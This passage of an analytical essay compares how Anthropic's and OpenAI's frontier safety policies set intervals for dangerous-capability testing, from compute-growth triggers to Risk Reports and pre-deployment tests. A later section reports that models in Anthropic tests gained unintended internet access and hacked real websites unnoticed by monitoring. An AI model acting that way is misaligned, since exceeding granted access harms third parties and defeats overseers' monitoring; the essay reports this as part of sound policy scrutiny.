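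In the autonomy tests, the buffer may have meant little in practice. It was supposed to be the gap between what Anthropic's staff called the "yellow line", the score at which they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and the "red line", the threshold itself. Stein-Perlman had accused the company of quietly turning a red line from version 1.0 into a yellow one, but withdrew the charge after an exchange in the comments. A commenter who reread the documents and mostly sided with Anthropic noticed that there was hardly any distance between the two lines. The red line was success on more than half of a broad class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the yellow line was success on at least half of five tasks that seemed to come from the same class. A model able to do 60 percent of all such tasks would still fall short of three passes out of five about 32 percent of the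 time. In the test's favour, a model had ten tries at each task.

Given this, dropping the number was more honest than continuing to publish it. But doing so also removed the original justification for the fourfold interval, which was that the buffer was wider than the interval. Anthropic kept the interval in 2024 and gave no new reason why a factor of four was small enough.

The old buffer would have been too narrow for the new timetable anyway. If rounds of tests start six months apart and each takes a month, seven months pass between the start of one round and the results of the next. At 35-fold a year, effective compute grows about eightfold in that time, so a model that had just passed its tests with a sixfold buffer could cross the threshold before the next results came in. Stein-Perlman suspected that the threefold figure for post-training was too high. But even if post-training only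 doubled effective compute each year, the growth over seven months would be 6.3-fold, still more than the buffer. Anthropic did not mention this problem, and its informal forecasts had to cover the same seven months.

### The argument over "routinely"

Stein-Perlman thought six months was fine for the time being and objected mainly to the word "routinely", which was how often Anthropic promised to carry out preliminary assessments. A comprehensive assessment followed only if a preliminary one showed that it was due. The post argues that this was weaker than the original policy and that Anthropic should have committed to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

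An Anthropic employee replied that this made no sense, because Stein-Perlman had just described the policy as requiring an assessment at least every six months and then asked for that. Stein-Perlman answered that if "routinely" means at least every two months, Anthropic could run a preliminary assessment five and a half months after the last comprehensive one, find that nothing was due, and not check again until seven and a half months had passed.

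The example is correct. If preliminary checks are *p* months apart, the longest possible wait before a comprehensive assessment begins is just under 6 + *p* months, and the results may take another month. With two months between checks, that comes to nearly nine months from the start of one round to the results of the next.

Another commenter, who seems to have been an outsider, thought the change was mainly meant to set when an assessment starts. Version 1.0 apparently required each assessment to be finished within three months of the end of the last one. That is awkward for a team that does not know how long the work will take, and it presumably explains the three-day delay. The commenter considered the new rule very reasonable. But because the six-month limit now applied to the start of an assessment, Anthropic could not quite claim to complete one every six months, and the commenter thought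 "routinely" was an unfortunate side effect of how the section was written.

By then the two sides disagreed about little. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic surely intended to wait no longer than six months, and invited the employee to say so outright. Stein-Perlman still objected that the policy was not clear enough for someone comparing companies to write that Anthropic had clearly committed to a fixed interval. The policy also failed what Stein-Perlman called the "LeCun test", after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of such dangers. A policy passes if it would still be adequate at a company whose leaders do not take the risks seriously.

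Stein-Perlman was right about the wording of the time condition, and Anthropic could very easily have fixed it, since nobody has to run a test to find out whether six months have passed. The wording matters more for the fourfold condition, which nobody discussed in the exchange. Effective compute has to be measured, so the time between measurements determines how far past fourfold a model can get before anyone notices.

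Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. A reviewer can easily check an interval by comparing two dates, without judging how dangerous a model is. But because the policy said "routinely" at one end of the process and "ideally" at the other, a reviewer would have had difficulty finding Anthropic in breach.

Stein-Perlman also worried that once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, it will be less reassuring that a company tested a model within the last six months and found it outside the buffer. At that stage, Stein-Perlman would want companies to test the final version of each model before releasing it, while recognising that this is costly, delays releases and gives companies a reason to rush.

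### SaferAI's criticism

SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on their risk management, considered the new policy weaker and vaguer than the old one, according to a comment under Stein-Perlman's post. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with qualitative descriptions, which amounted to asking the public to trust the company. Its main example was the autonomy threshold, which version 1.0 had set at a 50 percent success rate on listed tasks. Version 2.0 set it at the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work or to speed up AI progress dramatically. SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience, and warned that the company could shift such qualitative thresholds as its models improved.

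A reply in the same thread agreed that the threshold for AI research was much higher than the old one for autonomy, and that the policy as a whole was vaguer. But it argued that the old thresholds had never been as precise as SaferAI suggested, because Anthropic had described its listed tasks as examples and placeholders. Anthropic defended the change by saying that fixed tests might miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

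The criticism applies only partly to the interval, because Anthropic kept the factor of four and six months is as exact as three. It applies fully to the buffer, where Anthropic replaced a number with an estimate it called informal. SaferAI's point about experience is also fair here. Anthropic had learned from a year of testing that it could not measure the buffer, so it removed the requirement without setting a date for a better one.

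### Looser in some places, clearer in others

The most useful clarification was the starting point, which version 1.0 had left open. Anthropic now defined it as the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to act only if a test flagged a model, and a badly designed test could miss a dangerous one. Version 2.0 put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to make the case that a model was safe under its current safeguards. Weak evidence was supposed to count against the model. The value of this change depended on the two executives who judged the case, and one of them had a conflict of interest because he ran the company that wanted to release the model.

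Version 2.0 also dropped the words "including if this occurs mid-training" from the clause. This may have been the largest loosening, but it drew no comment in the exchange over "routinely". The new version refers to "new and existing models" without saying whether a partly trained model counts. Some of the text suggests that it does. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and the footnote about models near a threshold treats fourfold as the default limit on further training. But the wording could also be read as allowing a company to wait until the end of a training run before assessing the model.

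Even on the stricter reading, a model can grow well past fourfold during the month allowed for testing. In the 100-day run used as an example for version 1.0, the model reaches fourfold growth on day 25. If the assessment takes 30 days and training continues, the model has grown 8.8-fold by the time the results are ready. Version 1.0 set no deadline for a test during training, so the month is a clarification, but version 1.0 also had a sixfold buffer and required Anthropic to pause training after a positive test if the next level's security was not yet in place. Under version 2.0, Anthropic made its capability decision first. It had to pause training only if it had concluded that a model needed ASL-3 security and could not provide it. The pause then applied to any model at least as capable.

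### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

Anthropic revised the policy twice in the spring of 2025 without changing the interval. Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March, repeated the two conditions, the officer's discretion, the definition of effective compute and the one-month target word for word, apart from footnote numbers. Version 2.2, from 14 May, has the same text, and its changelog of every change since 2023 lists none to the interval after version 2.0. Anthropic also kept the word "routinely" in both versions, five and seven months after Stein-Perlman had objected to it.

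The content of an assessment did change. In version 2.1 Anthropic added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, at which a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It also split its threshold for AI research in two, one for automating an entry-level researcher's work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. It dropped an earlier promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels. Version 2.2 only narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security had to protect against.

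## Anthropic in 2026: Risk Reports in place of an assessment interval

Anthropic dropped both of its assessment triggers, the fourfold step in effective compute and the six-month limit, when it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mentions them only in the changelog entry for version 2.0 and contains no other assessment interval. The remaining deadlines concern other matters. For example, the board receives quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures.

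A testing interval could still exist outside the policy, because Anthropic notes in a footnote that it handles the specific requirements of laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

Anthropic now promises that it "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", whether or not it has released a new model. Each report must describe the dangers the company considers, the evidence about what each model can do and the safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

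Under version 3.0, each report covers all of Anthropic's public models. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones, which always includes a model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Two events call for a separate analysis between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report.
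- Anthropic determines that an internal model belongs in the reports. It then has 30 days to publish.

Either analysis can appear in a system card, the account of tests and safeguards that Anthropic publishes with a new model.

### Publishing is not testing

Under the 2024 policy, growth in a model triggered an assessment, which led to a decision about safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead had to produce reports on a schedule. Each report must include test results for every model it covers, so Anthropic must have tested each one at some point, but the policy doesn't say how recently.

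Suppose Anthropic tests and releases a model in January, and by June new agent software has made it far better at long tasks. The six-month trigger was meant for this situation and would have led to a new assessment in July. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could publish a Risk Report in July with the January results. The report would be weak, and Anthropic does promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but publishing it would not clearly break a rule.

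The reports leave a larger gap for models still in training, because they cover only models that Anthropic has deployed, either publicly or inside the company. Version 2.0 was vague about tests during training, but Anthropic did plan to track effective compute as a run progressed. Version 3.0 contains no such plan, so a model could pass a capability threshold during training and the policy would not require Anthropic to assess it until it was deployed.

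The 30-day limit for internal models has a similar weakness. It runs from the day Anthropic "determines" that a model poses significantly greater risks, and Anthropic set no deadline for deciding this. Staff could use a model for months before the 30 days began, although the next Risk Report would have to discuss the decision to deploy it if the model turned out to be in scope.

In exchange, outsiders can check the main promise by comparing the publication dates of two reports. Under the 2024 policy, they had to trust Anthropic's measurement of effective compute, and Stein-Perlman argued that the word "routinely" could allow weeks of delay.

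### Changes from version 3.1 to version 3.4

Anthropic kept the three-to-six-month schedule in every later version but changed which models count and how current a report must be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, changed how the company decides whether an internal model needs coverage in a Risk Report. Anthropic began to compare internal models with those in earlier Risk Reports instead of with its public models. If a report has already covered a powerful internal model, a second one like it no longer needs coverage, even though both are more dangerous than any public model. But if Anthropic has released a strong public model since the last report, an internal model only slightly ahead of it may now need coverage when it would not have before. Anthropic's policy page explains two other changes and describes the rest as smaller edits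 for style and clarity, which understates this one.

Version 3.2, from 29 April, did not change the timing. Version 3.3, from 26 May, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", meaning the separate analyses between reports. The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whose changelog lists no further change to that rule. A public model now needs a separate analysis if it is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has analysed publicly, in a Risk Report, a system card or elsewhere. For internal models, the rule now covers only the risks of misalignment in high-stakes settings and of automated research. It no longer mentions chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders cannot use an internal model to help make such weapons unless they steal it.

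The new comparison brings back a problem that Anthropic avoided in 2024 by comparing every model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic analyses the risks of each small upgrade in a system card, each upgrade becomes the baseline for the next, and the company may never judge a step "significant", however large the total change. This does less harm than it would under a testing rule, because Anthropic still publishes an analysis at every step and the next Risk Report has to cover all the public models. But a few pages in a system card may be much less thorough than a Risk Report.

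Version 3.4, from 8 July, allows a Risk Report to describe the company as it stood on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, and expected this to be easier if staff did not have to incorporate last-minute changes. That is reasonable for a long document, but it lengthens the time a model can be in use before a Risk Report covers it. If Anthropic releases a model the day after a coverage date, it can leave the model out of that report and first cover it in the next one, published six months after the first and almost seven months after the model's release.

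Anthropic's 2024 figures imply that effective compute in pretraining grows nearly twelvefold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 4.2-fold in seven months, so a company could pass the old fourfold mark between a model's release and its first appearance in a Risk Report. An analysis would be required sooner only if the model was judged significantly more capable.

### The reports so far

Anthropic has published two Risk Reports under the new policy, and a separate analysis between them:

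- *February 2026:* Anthropic published the first Risk Report with version 3.0.
- *April 2026:* Anthropic analysed whether Claude Mythos Preview posed a significant risk of harmful autonomous action.
- *14 August 2026:* Anthropic published the second Risk Report, which ran to 186 pages according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Counting from 24 February, Anthropic published its second report after 171 days, about ten days before the six-month limit. The report's coverage date was 15 July, exactly 30 days before publication. The rule allowing a gap between the two dates had taken effect a week before the coverage date. Anthropic does not appear to have published a third report by early December, but it is not due until mid-February 2027.

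The rule on separate analyses was easy to apply to the April analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, described a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. The coverage date mattered more in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the coverage date, 15 July, fell before the release of Claude Opus 5, so readers had to look elsewhere for information about that model.

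Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had been sceptical of periodic reports, but noted in February, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the first one at least let readers judge what to expect. After the August report, Mowshowitz admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Mowshowitz was less happy with the coverage date, because a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "like quite a while".

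Some of the August disclosures had little to do with capability tests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the filters had been missing for eleven months, so the lapse must have begun by September 2025, well before the first Risk Report. No assessment interval would have caught it, because the failure was in the safeguards, not in Anthropic's knowledge of its models' capabilities. A broad report can reveal such failures, but the February report did not lead to this one being corrected.

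The schedule also did not uncover a problem that Mowshowitz raised in reply to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would catch misbehaving models. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The lower estimate, given in the February report, had stood for almost six months.

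### How much is "significantly"?

The August report also disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily but the company does not plan to release. This case shows how hard a word like "significantly" is to apply, and why a number might not have worked better.

Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, without a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to its successor, Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of a public capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz estimated was about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. The gain on the index hardly seems significant, but the gain of more than twelve points over Mythos 5 on the researcher test does, especially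 since automated research is one of the two risks that the rule for internal models covers.

Anthropic could have set a trigger of nine points on the index, which is about six months of progress if 1.5 points is a month, and outsiders could have held the company to it. But Model 2 would have fallen far short of that trigger. Mowshowitz suspected that the index understated the model because Anthropic had built it for internal work and not given it a full range of general skills. A general measure of growth will miss a specialised model, and the fourfold step in effective compute, which Anthropic measured on pretrained models, had the same weakness.

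It would have been safer to require an analysis at a numerical threshold and also let someone require one earlier at their discretion. Anthropic had roughly this arrangement from 2024 to 2026, when the Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment that neither trigger required. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the numerical threshold and kept only the discretion.

Mowshowitz no longer takes such documents literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects a leading company to change the threshold, and if a model is plainly dangerous, to treat it as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. Mowshowitz would still like companies to honour their thresholds when they think a case shouldn't count, because people rushing towards a release will find reasons why it doesn't. The same pressure applies to the word "significantly", for which Anthropic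 has set no number that it would have to justify ignoring.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Its main argument for the rewrite was that if one careful developer paused while the rest went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This explains why Anthropic no longer wanted to promise a pause on its own, but it is a poor reason to drop an assessment interval. Although testing takes staff time and may delay a release, it does not give rivals the lead in the way that a long pause might.

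The difficulty of testing is a better reason. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. If test scores can no longer settle whether a model is below a threshold, Anthropic also needs a written argument about the risk, but it could have written one after every fourfold increase.

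The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite had pushed for it for about a year, and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. In 2024, Anthropic had made a similar complaint about the three-month cycle. Without a fixed interval, its teams can choose when to test, but executives who want to delay testing can also do so.

Anthropic still tracks how quickly its models improve. It once used this measure to decide when to test them, and now uses it to help judge whether a model has reached the policy's threshold for automated research. One way for a model to reach that threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress, which the company can't judge without tracking improvement. In August it concluded that the pace had not doubled in this way, though with less confidence than before.

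*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the new policy by the think tank GovAI, treats the Risk Reports as a commitment. By contrast, Anthropic says the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments. The reporting schedule is therefore one of the firmer parts of version 3.0.

Anthropic has since added a fixed delay outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait applies whether or not the model is found to be significantly riskier than the last, and it gives testers time to examine the model before it starts to help build its successor.

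## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026: the twofold interval and what replaced it

OpenAI chose the shortest interval of the three companies, a twofold increase in effective compute. Anthropic had only suggested an interval that short for its higher safety levels. OpenAI set this interval in the beta of its Preparedness Framework, published on 18 December 2023, and dropped it in version 2 on 15 April 2025, ten months before Anthropic gave up its own triggers.

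### Two wordings of the clause

OpenAI described the interval differently in two places. In its public summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to test all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". In the framework itself, it wrote that it would run its tests continually before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". It said that a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" would call for a test.

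The full document mainly requires OpenAI to catch any "non-trivial" change in a model's abilities, and it gives twofold growth as one example of when to test. On a strict reading, this could require a test after only 1.5-fold growth, if OpenAI had reason to think that the model's abilities had changed. But OpenAI decides which changes are non-trivial, so an outsider could hardly show that it had tested too late. It is easier to hold OpenAI to the summary, although the summary ties the twofold step to training runs and leaves out breakthroughs.

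The word "every" in the summary also affects how many tests are required. The 100-day training run in the earlier example ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model assessed, so a test at every doubling means tests on about days 12, 25, 50 and 100. The framework's wording gave the same schedule if OpenAI measured each increase from the last test, but it did not specify a starting point. If OpenAI measured from the last model it had released, it could argue that a single test soon after day 12 was enough, and effective compute could then grow another eightfold before the run ended.

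OpenAI did not define a "major algorithmic breakthrough" either. The two triggers overlap, since a more efficient training method also raises effective compute. But the breakthrough trigger can apply as soon as researchers find the method, before they use it in a large run. It can also apply to discoveries that barely affect pretraining, such as a better way to prompt a model or teach it to reason. Anthropic relied on its three-month limit to cover such gains.

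### What the beta left open

OpenAI did not define effective compute or say how to measure it. Anthropic had defined it only loosely three months earlier, but had suggested test loss as a measure. It is unclear why OpenAI chose a factor of two.

The beta sets no calendar schedule for tests. The closest it comes is a monthly report from the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, to the company's leaders and board, who could change how often they received it. The team could write this report without running any new tests. One of two worked examples describes "regular monthly evaluations" of a model that OpenAI expects to become dangerous, so someone at OpenAI may have had a monthly cycle in mind, but the company never made it a rule.

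The missing time limit matters most for a model that has finished training. Its pretraining compute no longer grows, even if its tools improve, so the twofold trigger may never apply to it again. OpenAI would have to retest the model only under the general duty to catch non-trivial changes, or if OpenAI judged one of the improvements to be a breakthrough.

OpenAI did not set a numerical safety buffer. With a twofold interval, the tests would have to detect the danger at half the effective compute of the capability threshold, or earlier, to guarantee a warning before a model crosses the threshold. If they detect it only at the threshold itself, a model can pass a test just below that level and reach nearly twice as much effective compute before the next one. In the 100-day run, a model that barely passed on day 25 could be above the threshold for almost all of the time until day 50.

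OpenAI had two partial substitutes for a buffer. The first was its scale of low, medium, high and critical risk, which it hoped would help it get ahead of growing threats. In cybersecurity, for example, a model counted as medium if it made skilled attackers much more productive, perhaps by halving the time they needed for key tasks. It counted as high if it could find and develop valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help. A medium score was therefore a warning, but OpenAI did not estimate how many doublings separated medium from high.

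The other substitute was forecasting. OpenAI's restrictions applied when a model reached a level of risk and also when the company forecast that it would. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, the Preparedness team discovers a much better prompting technique and projects that cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has adequate safeguards. Six months is a generous warning, equivalent to a buffer of about 2.8 times at the eightfold yearly growth in computation that Amodei cited in 2023. But this works only if the forecast is right, and OpenAI described its risk levels as speculative.

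Mowshowitz saw big advantages in OpenAI's plan to learn by releasing models gradually, but thought its biggest danger was failing to anticipate a sudden jump, which is when a forecast would be most needed. He also warned that a company could treat safety requirements as boxes to tick, which would make them worthless. The general duty to catch every non-trivial change gives some protection against this, because a company can't meet it just by completing a test at each doubling, but the protection works only if the company wants to honour the duty.

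### How results fed the scorecard

OpenAI planned to record its results in a scorecard covering four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The Preparedness team would test a version of the model without safeguards to set a "pre-mitigation" level for each kind. It would then repeat the tests with safeguards in place to set a "post-mitigation" level.

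A group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and recommend what to do. OpenAI's leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. A high pre-mitigation level in any one of the four categories required stronger security. The post-mitigation level determined whether OpenAI could release the model or develop it further.

The twofold interval mattered under this procedure because each new test could change a level, and a changed level could stop a release or a training run. In the beta, OpenAI published only a template of the scorecard, with "X%" in place of most test results, so readers could see which tests it had in mind but not which scores would separate the levels.

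In version 2, OpenAI dropped its method for determining the post-mitigation level, which was to rerun capability tests on a model with safeguards. It called this a "flawed approach" and began to assess each safeguard separately. It also renamed the scorecard the Capabilities Report.

### Version 2: tests before deployment

In version 2, OpenAI removed the twofold increase in compute as a trigger for tests and did not replace it with another compute step or a time limit. It also removed the monthly report and the trigger for algorithmic breakthroughs. The main trigger is now the deployment of a model.

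The framework covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's written account of how it will protect against a danger and how well the protections work. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that are covered:

- every frontier model that it plans to release to the public
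- any agentic system, meaning one that can carry out tasks on its own, that substantially advances the capability frontier, including important ones used only inside the company
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it, if this makes the earlier reports no longer applicable
- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one) with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability

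The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. OpenAI's leadership can also act without the group's participation, as it could under the beta.

Deployment has advantages as a trigger for testing. Nobody has to estimate effective compute to know that a release is coming, and OpenAI tests the model that people will use. Stein-Perlman asked for something similar in 2024 when criticising Anthropic's six-month interval. A rule based on release also covers a model that has improved greatly through reinforcement learning on an old base, even though a measure based on pretraining might show almost no growth.

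Version 2 is weakest on testing before deployment. Under the beta, OpenAI was to test routinely during training. Under version 2, it will select "an appropriate checkpoint" to cover only if its forecasts and threat models (its accounts of how a danger could lead to harm) suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. For the 100-day run, the beta called for four tests, while version 2 calls for one at deployment, plus one at a checkpoint if OpenAI sees a reason for it.

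This fits badly with OpenAI's rule for the Critical threshold, which applies during development. OpenAI promised to halt further work on a model that reached the threshold until it had specified the necessary safeguards. To apply the rule, it has to know when a model in training reaches that threshold. Version 2 does call for tests "during development", but it sets no schedule, so OpenAI is not obliged to test for the danger until it has correctly forecast it. OpenAI may well test more than it has to. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that tests of the unreleased model Astra had left the company unable to rule out Critical capability.

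### Small updates

OpenAI treats small updates more leniently than new frontier models. In a footnote to version 2, it says that distilled, fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model that did not cross a High threshold will usually need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly.

That is reasonable for a single minor update. A company that changes a chatbot's tone shouldn't have to repeat laboratory studies on biological weapons. But if OpenAI doesn't test the update, it has to notice an unexpected gain some other way, perhaps from ordinary benchmarks or users' reports. A model could improve at one dangerous task without the improvement showing up in either.

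Small updates can also add up. Five successive updates that each raise effective compute by 15 percent about double it. Under the beta, the fifth would have required a test if OpenAI measured from the last model tested. Under version 2, OpenAI can judge each update insignificant, and it has not said whether it compares an update with the previous release or with the last model fully assessed. Anthropic had chosen the last model fully assessed six months earlier.

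Fine-tuning can also produce large gains. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is further training on an existing model, and OpenAI gave advances in reasoning as a reason for revising the framework. OpenAI's most important reasoning models count as frontier models and get a full test before release anyway. The doubtful cases are the versions in between, whose gains still have to be measured.

### Automated tests and deep dives

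Version 2 splits testing into two parts. *Scalable evaluations* are automated tests that measure a proxy for a dangerous ability. *Deep dives* are slower investigations, which may include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, studies in a biology laboratory or tests by outside organisations.

Every covered model goes through the automated tests before deployment. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then has three main options: find that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive.

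Anthropic used its preliminary check of 2024 for a similar purpose, to decide whether a comprehensive assessment was necessary. But Anthropic looked for growth in general abilities since the last such assessment, while OpenAI uses automated tests to look for signs of the dangerous ability itself. OpenAI's more direct approach can catch a model that has become good at planning a cyberattack, for example, even if its general abilities have hardly grown.

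OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous models that set off an alarm. Frequent releases make both more important. Suppose the tests wrongly flag one harmless model in twenty. A company that tests four models a year gets a false alarm about once in five years, while a company that tests twenty gets about one a year and needs experts to investigate each one. The company may be tempted to raise the score that triggers an alarm, which lowers recall.

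Deep dives are supposed to correct for this by checking whether the automated tests measure the right thing. OpenAI called them "periodic" when it explained the new version, but it set no period. Under the procedure itself, a deep dive follows only when the Safety Advisory Group thinks it needs more evidence. If no automated test reaches its indicative threshold, the group may end its review there. A faulty test that gives every model a low score could therefore go uncorrected for a long time. OpenAI could have addressed this with little extra work by requiring one deep dive a year in each area of risk, whatever the automated scores.

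OpenAI also changed what the tests have to include. In 2023 it planned to fine-tune a version of the model for each particular misuse. Under version 2, it tests with the strongest settings, the best available agent software and a model variant that rarely refuses dangerous requests, but it matches the method to the access an attacker would have. For example, it would fine-tune a model if it planned to release the weights. Matching tests to access makes sense for misuse through ChatGPT, where OpenAI controls what users can do, but it tells the company less about what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

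Because techniques keep improving, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what a model can do. It promises to watch for new techniques and to "reassess our evaluations as needed". This is the closest version 2 comes to setting a time for testing gains made after pretraining. It isn't clear whether OpenAI means to test old models again or only to improve the tests for new ones.

### Does the reason support the change?

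OpenAI explained that it could now develop and release better models more often because advances in reasoning "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds that improvements sometimes come "without major new training runs", so tests have to keep up with a faster pace.

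That is a good reason to test more often than at every doubling of training compute. If a model gains new abilities while its compute barely grows, tests scheduled by compute can miss the change, and testing before each release is a sensible way to catch it. But this doesn't justify dropping the twofold interval, which covers the weeks or months of a large training run before anyone plans a release. OpenAI could have kept the interval for large runs and added the new rule for everything else.

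Automated tests make the old promise easier to keep. In 2023, an assessment at each doubling meant preparing models fine-tuned for several kinds of misuse. By 2025, OpenAI had a growing suite of tests that took much less work to run. If it can run the suite on every one of its frequent releases, it should also be able to run it four times in a 100-day training run.

The beta already had a trigger that suited the new situation, a major algorithmic breakthrough. Teaching models to reason is a very clear example of one. OpenAI could have defined the term and kept the trigger.

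A better argument for dropping the number, which OpenAI did not make, is that reasoning makes effective compute harder to measure. On mathematics problems, a reasoning model might match an older kind of model trained with fifty times as much compute, while on general knowledge questions it might barely beat one trained with the same amount. The factor therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and also on how long the tester lets the model think. A twofold rule would also require weekly assessments if reinforcement learning produced gains equivalent to doubling effective compute every week.

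Those are serious problems, and Anthropic had faced some of them in 2024. It responded by measuring growth on tasks related to the risks and keeping a limit in months alongside the factor of four. OpenAI could have done the same, chosen a larger factor, or required only the automated tests at each step. The difficulty of measuring effective compute is a reason to change the interval or rely more on the calendar, but not to drop fixed intervals for long training runs.

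### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI did not announce that it had dropped the twofold interval. The change log in version 2 has twelve points, some of them quite minor. They include giving lower priority to safety drills and removing the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels had played no part in OpenAI's practical work. Neither the twofold increase nor the trigger for breakthroughs is in the log. OpenAI called the list "key changes", so it did not claim the list was complete, but the interval was one of very few numbers in the beta that governed what OpenAI itself had to do.

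The announcement doesn't mention it either. It describes the new tests under the heading "Scalable evaluations to support more frequent testing". Released models may be tested more often, but the new rules require less testing than the old ones for a model in the middle of a long training run.

When OpenAI dropped the "medium" level, it also gave up one of the beta's substitutes for a safety buffer, because a move from low to medium had given formal warning that high might be next. OpenAI now promises to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before it has made a formal decision. How early that work starts depends on how good OpenAI's forecasts are.

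In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman credited version 2 with a more sensible structure and clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. Stein-Perlman also welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the beta had covered in a single sentence. But the post judged the framework "underspecified and totally inadequate" overall, partly because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Without that, Stein-Perlman wrote, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

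The same criticism applies to the rules on timing. OpenAI must test a small update if the update's gains are "unexpectedly significant" and a checkpoint if OpenAI's forecasts justify testing it. Two careful people could apply these rules to the same model and disagree about whether OpenAI must test it.

Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the framework. OpenAI had argued that persuasion risks need a response from society as a whole and do not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called this "entirely unpersuasive" and replied that the need for a wider response does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. The removal affects testing because OpenAI's promise to test before deployment applies only to the categories it tracks under the framework. Under the beta, each doubling would have called for a new assessment of whether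 a model could persuade people to act against their own interests.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published a second document in May 2026 to meet its legal duties under California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act. In the announcement, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies relevant parts of the framework to specific regulations. The two documents overlap, but the new one uses legal compute thresholds to determine which models it covers. OpenAI's rules therefore include compute thresholds again, but these don't affect how often OpenAI must assess its models.

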